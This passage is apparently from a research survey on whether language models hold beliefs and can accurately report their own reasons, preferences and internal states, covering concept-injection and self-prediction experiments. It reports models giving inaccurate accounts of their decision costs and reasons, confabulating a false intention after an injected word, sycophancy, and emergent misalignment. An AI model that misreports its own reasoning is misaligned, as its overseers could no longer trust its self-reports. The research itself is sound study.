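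About half of the variance in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. If its probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation among answers that followed the same passage would typically be about 7. So when we repeat a question in new conversations, much of the apparent noise comes from real differences between the conversations.

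They then sampled 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers after one passage helped to predict answers after another, so the conversations had something in common. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. This is also a second reason to doubt that z only summarises the case, since the patient's profile is the same after every passage.

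These results suggest that training gives a model a range of likely beliefs about a case and that the reasoning in a particular conversation narrows that range. The resulting belief is arguably still the model's, even if the passage is simply new evidence in the prompt that would sway any competent reader. People's own written notes also sway them, and we still attribute the resulting beliefs to them.

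Philosophers disagree about which entity holds such a belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour what they call the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They reject the hardware as the believer because one conversation may move between servers and one chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers instead attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread of the conversation, which can continue even if the service switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model can't use the old one's internal states and has to rebuild its own from the transcript. If the first model had already planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the second might choose another rhyme.

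We can test whether the thread is a useful unit of measurement. It is if answers from before the switch predict answers after it as well as they predict each other. Otherwise, we should measure the two models separately.

### Characters with beliefs of their own

A belief could also belong to a persona, a stable character that a model adopts. In his blog post, Wilder asks whether a language model is a platform for simulating agents with different beliefs, or an agent with its own beliefs beneath the characters it plays.

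How the model acquired the character matters a lot. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They measured whether the models defended such outdated claims when a user replied that many experts disagreed. They also used probes to test whether the models' activations represented the claims as true.

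Instructions to play a character changed what the models said but had little effect on the activations. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had similarly shallow effects. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. With more thorough character training, the model defended them 62% of the time, and the probes found a somewhat larger change. The largest internal change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The model with emergent misalignment defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time.

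It therefore seems reasonable to attribute the beliefs behind a simple role-play to the model or the conversation, and to attribute beliefs to a persona only when training has instilled it more deeply. Beckmann and Butlin similarly distinguish shallow roles from stable personas. They take seriously both the view that a conversation contains two minds in succession if its persona changes halfway through, and the view that every conversation with the same persona involves the same mind. They admit that the first view has a drawback, because the new persona still has access to everything the old one worked out earlier.

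Someone could reject both views and still find personas useful for prediction. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas are fictional characters, which a model generates much as a novelist might. We can predict what Sherlock Holmes will infer from a muddy boot without thinking he exists.

The method of many questions could test these proposals too. An experimenter could estimate z while a model plays one character and see how well that estimate predicts the model's answers when it plays another. Smolin and Wilder have so far made this comparison only between passages of reasoning. A doctor may want to know how likely a model thought kidney disease was when it advised against a test. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that she should ask in the same conversation, because the model may arrive at a different degree of belief in a new one.

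## Whether a model knows its own choices better than an observer does

The doctor may also want to know why the model advised against the test. She could ask the model, or look at its advice about many other patients and work out what that advice depends on. Researchers have compared the two approaches for explaining a model's past choices and for predicting what it will do next.

### The reason a model gives

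In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model also had to name, in the same reply, the one attribute that mattered most to its choice. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models with 14 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning.

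They then worked out each model's reasons from the outside. Using its choices on 400 problems, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute:

logit Pr(chooses A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here d is drug A's level on an attribute minus drug B's, where low is −1, medium is 0 and high is 1. Each β is a weight, and β × d is the attribute's contribution to the choice. For example, a model might have weights of 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on durability, and the drugs are equal on adherence, the contributions are 1.5, 2 and −1. They add up to 2.5, so if β₀ is 0, the model should choose A about 92% of the time. Its main reason is safety, even though it gives efficacy more weight, because the drugs differ more on safety.

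On new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80% of the time, but the models named the attribute with the largest contribution only 61% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

The figure of 61% makes the models' answers look worse than they are. Freedman and Toni define the main reason as the attribute that most favours the option the formula predicts. In a fifth of cases the formula predicts the wrong option, so its "main reason" favours an option the model turned down, and we can hardly expect the model to name it. Without those cases, the match could be as high as 76%. Some of the remaining mismatches are close calls. The models disagreed with the formula 42% of the time in the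 quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. However, no more than three attributes can favour the chosen option, so picking one of them at random would match the formula at least a third of the time.

### Whether the formula finds the real reason

A mismatch is evidence against the model's self-report only if the formula is right about the cause, and Freedman and Toni say they don't treat the formula as ground truth. The formula assumes that a model applies the same weights to every problem. A model might instead give safety a lot of weight when a drug is unsafe and very little otherwise. "Safety" could then be the correct explanation for a particular choice that the formula attributes to efficacy.

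Freedman and Toni therefore also tested how changing the problems affected the model's choices. In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the formula's, they removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 60% and 31%.

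This is much better evidence than the formula's fit, because it doesn't depend on the formula being right. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the missing information, since two answers to the same problem, sometimes with the options reordered or relabeled, disagreed about 27% of the time across the whole study. The attributes that the models named in these cases may therefore have had little influence on their choices. But these are only the cases where the two reasons differed, and the experiment doesn't show that the models reach their decisions by adding up weights.

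### The costs a model says it attaches to mistakes

Advice about a patient also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight that models report giving to each kind of mistake with the weight that their decisions imply. It uses the same four models and four medical settings as Yamin and colleagues' work on reported probabilities. In each setting, a model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

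Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out, so deferring is best. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9, diagnosing would be best. An observer who knows the probabilities can therefore use a model's decisions to estimate its penalties, or at least their ratios, since doubling every penalty in this example would leave the best decision the same. Yamin and colleagues looked for the penalties that best fitted each model's decisions, assuming that a model is more likely to choose an action when the action's expected penalty is lower.

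They also asked each model to state its costs, both in general and for particular patients. They then combined each set of costs with the model's reported probabilities and checked how often the result matched the model's decisions.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
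| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 stated costs that predicted its decisions less accurately than a random pick among the three actions, which would be right 33% of the time. The models generally exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm.

The comparison favours the observer somewhat, because Yamin and colleagues scored the inferred costs on the same decisions they had fitted them to. The fit adjusted only two ratios, so this advantage can't explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points, though it could easily explain Llama's gap of one. A high score also doesn't always mean that a model weighs costs carefully. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and the fit could reproduce this by setting the cost of deferral close to zero.

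The inferred costs also changed when they shouldn't have. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which added no information about the patient or the harm a mistake would do. So it is hard to say that a model has one true set of costs that it failed to report. The inferred costs are a good summary of how it decides with one kind of prompt.

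They still have some use beyond that prompt. Yamin and colleagues used them to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if the prompt told it which costs to apply, and the predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. But when the prompt supplied the correct probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26, because the probabilities had also changed the costs.

The observer in this study relied partly on the model's own reports, because it inferred the costs from the model's decisions together with its reported probabilities. Random errors in those probabilities made little difference. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted them by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. A consistent error would be more serious, because the observer would infer wrong costs that fit the wrong probabilities, as with the farmer's two sets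 of numbers. In practice, the best approach was still to ask the model about the patient and infer its priorities from its decisions.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model's explanations are difficult to score because nobody has a list of the true reasons. Predictions are easier to score, since we can run the model and see what it does.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of answers they hadn't given. A typical question was what the second character of the model's output would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning. At first, they did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer would.

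Binder and colleagues then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same facts about it. If a model learns about itself only from such examples, the other models should predict its behaviour just as well, or better if they are more capable. The table shows how often each model's predictions were right on new kinds of task.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
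|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. More training didn't help the observing model much either, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at around 35% accuracy, after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about what GPT-4o would do. When GPT-4o then predicted its own behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22%, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

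Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would begin to work out its answer, get as far as "Fuji", and then pick out the second letter. People often do something similar. Someone asked whether they would order tea or coffee may decide which they would like. They think about the drinks rather than themselves, as in the transparency account of self-knowledge, and they can be right without knowing why they prefer one.

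Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would call the main character of a story, presumably because they couldn't compose a long text internally before answering. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting their own sycophancy, which is the kind of thing users would most like a model to tell them about. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time.

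### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Similarity alone might also explain why a model predicts itself better than another model does. Llama and GPT-4o had different training and may generalize differently from the same examples. Llama could then be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama without introspecting.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for resemblance between models. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences with one small difference that made only one of them grammatical. They asked each model which sentence was better English and calculated the probability it assigned to each. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match a very similar model's probabilities.

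Some models in the study differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Such a model's answers matched the probabilities of its near-copies as well as they matched its own. Answers generally matched the probabilities of more similar models better, but being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. Even the match between a model's answers and its own probabilities was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.25. Song, Mahowald and Hu found the same pattern when they asked models which of two words better continued a text, including nonsense texts with no correct continuation.

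The study is weaker evidence about self-reports than it seems, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, not about the model. If a model answers from what it has read about grammar, an answer that differs from its probabilities isn't a mistake about itself. The largest models were more accurate when they answered the question than when Song and colleagues inferred an answer from the models' probabilities, so they were probably using knowledge that the probabilities reflect less well. The results do show that a linguist can't rely on a model's grammatical judgements to find out which sentences it is likely to produce.

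The two studies don't contradict each other, because Song, Mahowald and Hu used models with no special training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training. To find out whether resemblance explains the ability they found after training, one could train a near-twin of Llama on the same examples to predict Llama's behaviour. If the twin did as well as Llama, Llama would have no special access to its own behaviour, although both models might still make their predictions by simulating themselves. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report certain internal signals, also leaves the question of special access open and suggests training a different model to make the same reports.

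### What counts as privileged access

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which we can notice in ourselves without watching what we do. Researchers disagree about whether introspection in language models requires privileged access.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, think a model can introspect without knowing its own states better than an observer does. They require only that its report be accurate and causally connected to the state it describes. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and, when describing how it wrote it, said it had read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done this, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human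 writers talk about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's other example is temperature, which affects how random a model's output is. A model can't look up its own temperature, but when they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from the sentence, it was sometimes right. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and judged the temperature to be low because the sentence was plain and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote a much stranger sentence about stampeding hordes and judged the temperature to be high. The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the report, so Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

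Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected, because anybody could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

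Song and colleagues then tested the temperature reports on four GPT and Gemini models. When prompted for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when prompted for a factual one, they nearly always reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. The researchers also had each model judge sentences by the other models. The models were no more accurate than guessing on their own sentences or on other models' sentences, and they did no better on their own.

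These results show that the reports were unreliable, but Comșa and Shanahan had already said that Gemini's judgements weren't always accurate, and they hadn't tried to measure how often it was right. The disagreement is partly about a definition. If Carruthers is right that people learn their own beliefs by interpreting themselves, much human self-knowledge works roughly as Comșa and Shanahan describe. But the stricter definition is more useful for someone deciding whether to question a model or study its behaviour, because a report that anyone could have produced from the same text is no better than an observer's judgement.

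The condition about effort is necessary because someone with a model's weights and enough time could find out anything about it by running a copy and calculating every activation. With the condition, we compare what the model can report about itself with what an observer could find out with the same effort.

The test also sets a very high standard. An observer who wants to know the second character of Llama's answer can ask Llama the original question, which takes about as much computation as asking it to predict the character. Binder and colleagues admit that one could simply run the model in their tasks, so their result would fail the test if the observer may question the model. Song and colleagues still cite that result as evidence of privileged access, even though they let the observer prompt the model in the temperature case. They need to say more clearly what the observer may do.

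### A test with a known answer

A self-report would be more valuable if it told us something an observer would need many questions to find out, such as how a model weighs the things it cares about. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report such preferences. The researchers had given the models these preferences, so they knew the right answers.

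Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. His preferences were random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. He was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so nobody could guess his preferences from common sense. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights.

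Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had chosen. This shows that the models had learned the preferences. It also supports the observer's method, which here recovered something close to a known cause.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models could say something true about their preferences that they hadn't read anywhere and couldn't have inferred from choices in the conversation.

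Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations to about 0.75 for the other half. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences that the experimenters hadn't instilled. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings may have separately taught it to say that it likes them, so that its answers don't depend on what drives its choices. The models were also speaking for characters, so a model could have learned from the examples that Macbeth likes low ceilings, much as it might learn a fact about anyone else. Another model trained on the same choices might report this equally well. The study didn't make that comparison, so it is evidence that self-reports can be accurate, but not that models have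 privileged access.

In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show that a model can act on preferences well before it can state them. They gave an open model, Qwen3-32B, the same kind of training and tested it during that training. After 1,000 steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although its training had not included reporting. Smaller models learned to choose well but never to report accurately.

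Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs that the accurate reports came from the preferences themselves. They trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. They then estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means that the two tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate models scored 0.34 on average and the others 0.08. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to tell from a single model's score whether it reported accurately, but the difference in averages suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices more often than inaccurate reports do.

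Even so, an observer could learn the model's preferences at least as easily by watching it choose as by asking it. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each set of weights from 16 decisions, each answered with a single letter, while they averaged the model's reports over 24 longer answers. But the observer had the model's exact probability for each option and knew that the model was adding up five weighted attributes. Someone who didn't know which attributes mattered would need many more decisions, and might do better to ask the model first.

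## Whether a model can detect and report its internal states

A model's report about itself can match its choices without coming from whatever drives those choices. Researchers can test for a connection by changing something inside the model, keeping the input text the same, and checking whether the model's statements about itself also change.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection on Anthropic's Claude models. A language model computes its activations in a series of stages called layers. To find the pattern of activations for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the average activations at that layer for similar requests about other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while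 it processed an unrelated text.

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. When he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, apparently about loudness or shouting.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria, including being accurate, grounded and internal. A report is grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different report. If a model says it is a neural network only because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded. The state must also influence the report internally, so a report doesn't count if the model inferred its state by rereading its own earlier words.

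The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to test. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to say "love", and we ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the injection. The answer is true, but the model hadn't registered the thought before saying the word. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected anything at all. An impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests that the model represents something about its own state. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't identify the representation.

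Lindsey tried 50 words, and counted a success only if the model stayed coherent, named the right concept, and said it had detected something before mentioning the word. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, so lucky guesses can't explain the successes. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions it would normally answer no.

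The model often missed weak injections, and when injections were strong, the injected concept dominated its answers. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

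Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models success was only weakly related to general ability. Training after pretraining mattered more. Models with only pretraining raised so many false alarms that they showed no real ability to detect injections. All the models predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these rates may not hold for later ones.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an everyday self-report. Lindsey showed Claude an unrelated sentence, made its reply the single word "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often said it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. The injection had no such effect if it came after the reply. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but its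 claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

### Detecting something without knowing what it is

To pass Lindsey's main test, a model had to both report that a concept had been injected and name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these abilities separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama reported an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

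"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had some grasp of the injected concept, we would instead expect wrong guesses related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

The models may also have guessed the right word without detecting the concept. The injection continued while they wrote their answers, and continuously injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" eventually. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right word much less often when the injection was in a later layer. Right guesses also came later in an answer than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer, compared with about 12. Lindsey also kept injecting during the answers, so Claude may sometimes have detected only that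 something was odd, then written the right word because of the continued injection.

Some of the detections are doubtful as well. During injections at one of the more reliable layers, Qwen said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests that it tends to say yes to this kind of question.

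In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what a model detects when it correctly reports an injection. They set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which here means that nobody could work out the report from the input alone. (Song and colleagues' stricter test also compares how much computation it takes to find out.) The other is second-order computation, which means the model must represent something about its own representations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection. A simple program could also print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers passed a threshold. It would detect injections reliably without representing its state as a state.

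Concept injection provides privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's test, the model's state was unusual only on trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added what they call a "gaslight" condition, in which there was no injection but the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

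Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which roughly reproduced Claude's results on the original test, often described these trials as injections. This was partly because the question offered only "injected thought" or "nothing" as answers, and a model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread has some reason to reject "nothing". But the models also failed when Singh and colleagues added manipulation of the text as a third option. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said nothing had happened.

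A model could introspect and still fail the test with three options, because introspection doesn't require knowing where a state came from. Someone with a tune in their head may not know whether they heard it in a shop or just remembered it, but they know it's there. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their origin. Their result shows that a model's "yes" is poor evidence that it has detected a change to its activations, since it may have detected only that something was odd. The result doesn't show that the models can't introspect.

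### Reporting the strength of one's own beliefs

These experiments concern isolated concepts. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could report the strength of conflicting beliefs. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions that the models could normally answer, along with a false suggestion. In one prompt, they attributed to Encyclopedia Britannica the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car, and then asked who made it. The model reasons before it answers.

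To measure the strength of each candidate answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took the activations at one layer and one point in the reasoning. They put these into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Nissan, they counted Nissan as present at that layer and point. They repeated this across the reasoning and calculated

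belief dominance of an answer = places where the answer is present / places tested.

If Nissan is present in 600 of 1,000 places and Fiat in 200, their belief dominance is 0.6 and 0.2, and Nissan leads by 0.4. For Gemma, the true answer typically led by 0.45 without a suggestion, but trailed by 0.35 when the prompt simply asserted the false answer. The false answer gained more when it was attributed to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the losing answer during the reasoning by adding activations in which it was present. This moved the model's final preference towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

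The measure clearly captures something that affects the answer, but it is doubtful that this is belief. When Gemma was instructed to trust its own knowledge in a conflict, the two answers were about equally strong. When it was instructed to treat the user as authoritative, the false answer led by 0.49. Neither instruction is evidence about who made the car. Both are about which answer to give. Similarly, an employee who has to repeat a client's mistake may have "Fiat" in mind while believing that Nissan made the car. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, but beliefs guide behaviour only together with goals. Belief dominance seems to mix beliefs with goals, and may be closer to the strength of an intended answer.

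Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then sorted the scores for each answer into low, medium and high, and asked the models to predict these labels. The prompt showed 30 labeled questions, ten for each label, then a new one to label. It described the labels only as "brain activation" scores, so the model had to work out from the examples what they meant. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On the factual questions, Llama labeled the true answer's score correctly 46% of the time and the false answer's 54%. Gemma's figures were 48% and 42%. On a harder task, working out what a pronoun referred to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama only 34% to 35%.

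Singh and colleagues suspected that the labels could be predicted from the words of the questions. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a model looks up for each name before any further processing. These numbers are the same wherever the name appears. Each classifier received only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome" for the false claim that Rome is the capital of France, so it had no information about the claim's source or whether there was a conflict.

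| Strength to predict, factual questions | Model itself | Classifier given the subject and the false answer | Classifier given the true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every case. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers used simple properties such as how common a name is, since earlier work has linked a name's frequency to how well models recall facts and how far they follow the prompt.

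The comparison is uneven because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. But it does show that the names contain enough information to reach these scores, which is all Singh and colleagues needed to show. The models may still have used their internal states, but we can't tell from this test.

For further evidence, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected activations for the false answer while Gemma was reading the question, without changing the text. Gemma then rated the false answer's strength as high on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that this would also happen if Gemma were working out the label from the names, because the injection would disturb that calculation. I think they are right, because the injection shows only that the representation of "Fiat" affects Gemma's label, and representations of words in the question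 affect almost everything a model writes.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strengths while the model reasoned toward an answer, but asked for the labels in a separate run without that reasoning. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the model can predict the strengths in another conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs about the same case vary between conversations, so a correct prediction could still differ from what the model believes when it makes the prediction.

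Keeping the words the same throughout stops them from giving the answer away. *In-Context Neurofeedback* does this to test whether models can control their internal states, rather than report them. A model has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and raise a score without knowing how the experimenters calculate it. The score comes from a probe that reads a property such as positive sentiment or truth from the model's activations. Because the sentence stays the same, the model can raise the score only by changing its activations.

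In the neurofeedback test, four open models showed a statistically significant effect in 45 of 120 comparisons, but all the effects were small. For truth, only 8 of 40 comparisons were significant. This is weak evidence of control, although failing such an unusual task doesn't show that a model has no access to its internal states. Lindsey found clearer effects with a much easier task. When told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, Claude models represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to. Their instructions specified what to change, whereas the models in the neurofeedback test had to work it out from the scores.

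### Which parts of a model carry the report

Singh and colleagues think researchers can't settle whether a model has second-order representations just by questioning it, and also need to look at its internal workings. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made those workings easier to study by giving models a test with only eleven possible answers. Each prompt contains ten labelled words. The experimenters inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or say "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't get clues from text it has already written.

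Zou and colleagues injected concepts into three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When nothing was injected, they correctly said "none" 63% to 89% of the time. Random patterns of the same size as the concepts produced results below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance.

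Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model they found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, that influence whether the model reports anything. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" much more often. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help determine which word the model names. When they took the gate outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router outputs from a run with an injection at another, the models named the second word about 39% of the time and the first only 3% to 5%.

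The gate heads respond more to some concepts than to others. The concepts that models located well caused changes in the activations that better matched what these heads respond to, though the changes weren't much larger. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's results, because the content of an injection can affect whether a model detects it even if the model can't say what the content is.

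Zou and colleagues think detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't just translate the change into words. This is reasonable on Lindsey's criteria. But Singh and colleagues could reply that we would also expect their simple alarm program to contain a gate that opens for certain patterns. Zou and colleagues' study shows which components the reports depend on, but not that any of them represents the model's own state as such.

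Atkinson and colleagues examine whether a model uses the same internal information to make a choice and to report its reasons, a question closer to ordinary self-knowledge. Their models had learned preferences from examples of choices, and some could report those preferences accurately. In those models, the newly trained weights that mattered most for choosing and those that mattered most for reporting were both in layer 38 of 64. In the models with inaccurate reports, layer 38 also mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing.

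To check this, Atkinson and colleagues switched off all the new weights except those that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed only between a twelfth and an eighth as many sets of weights to recover the same share of their normal behaviour. Which layers are trained also seems to matter. A 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to choose well but not to report accurately gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

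### From injected concepts to ordinary beliefs

If a model can detect an injected concept, its internal states can affect what it says about itself without first appearing in the text, so its self-reports can't all be stock descriptions of how language models behave. But an injection disturbs the model's processing from outside, and its ordinary beliefs don't, so being able to detect injections may not help it report those beliefs.

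*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* compares the two cases using simple internal signals. Small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned to report, for example, how active one of their neurons was at a given word. After ordinary training on correct examples, their reports closely matched the natural values. But when the experimenters overwrote a value, the reports often didn't match the new one, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information about the text, which the paper calls causal bypass. Training the models on overwritten values as well removed most of the problem.

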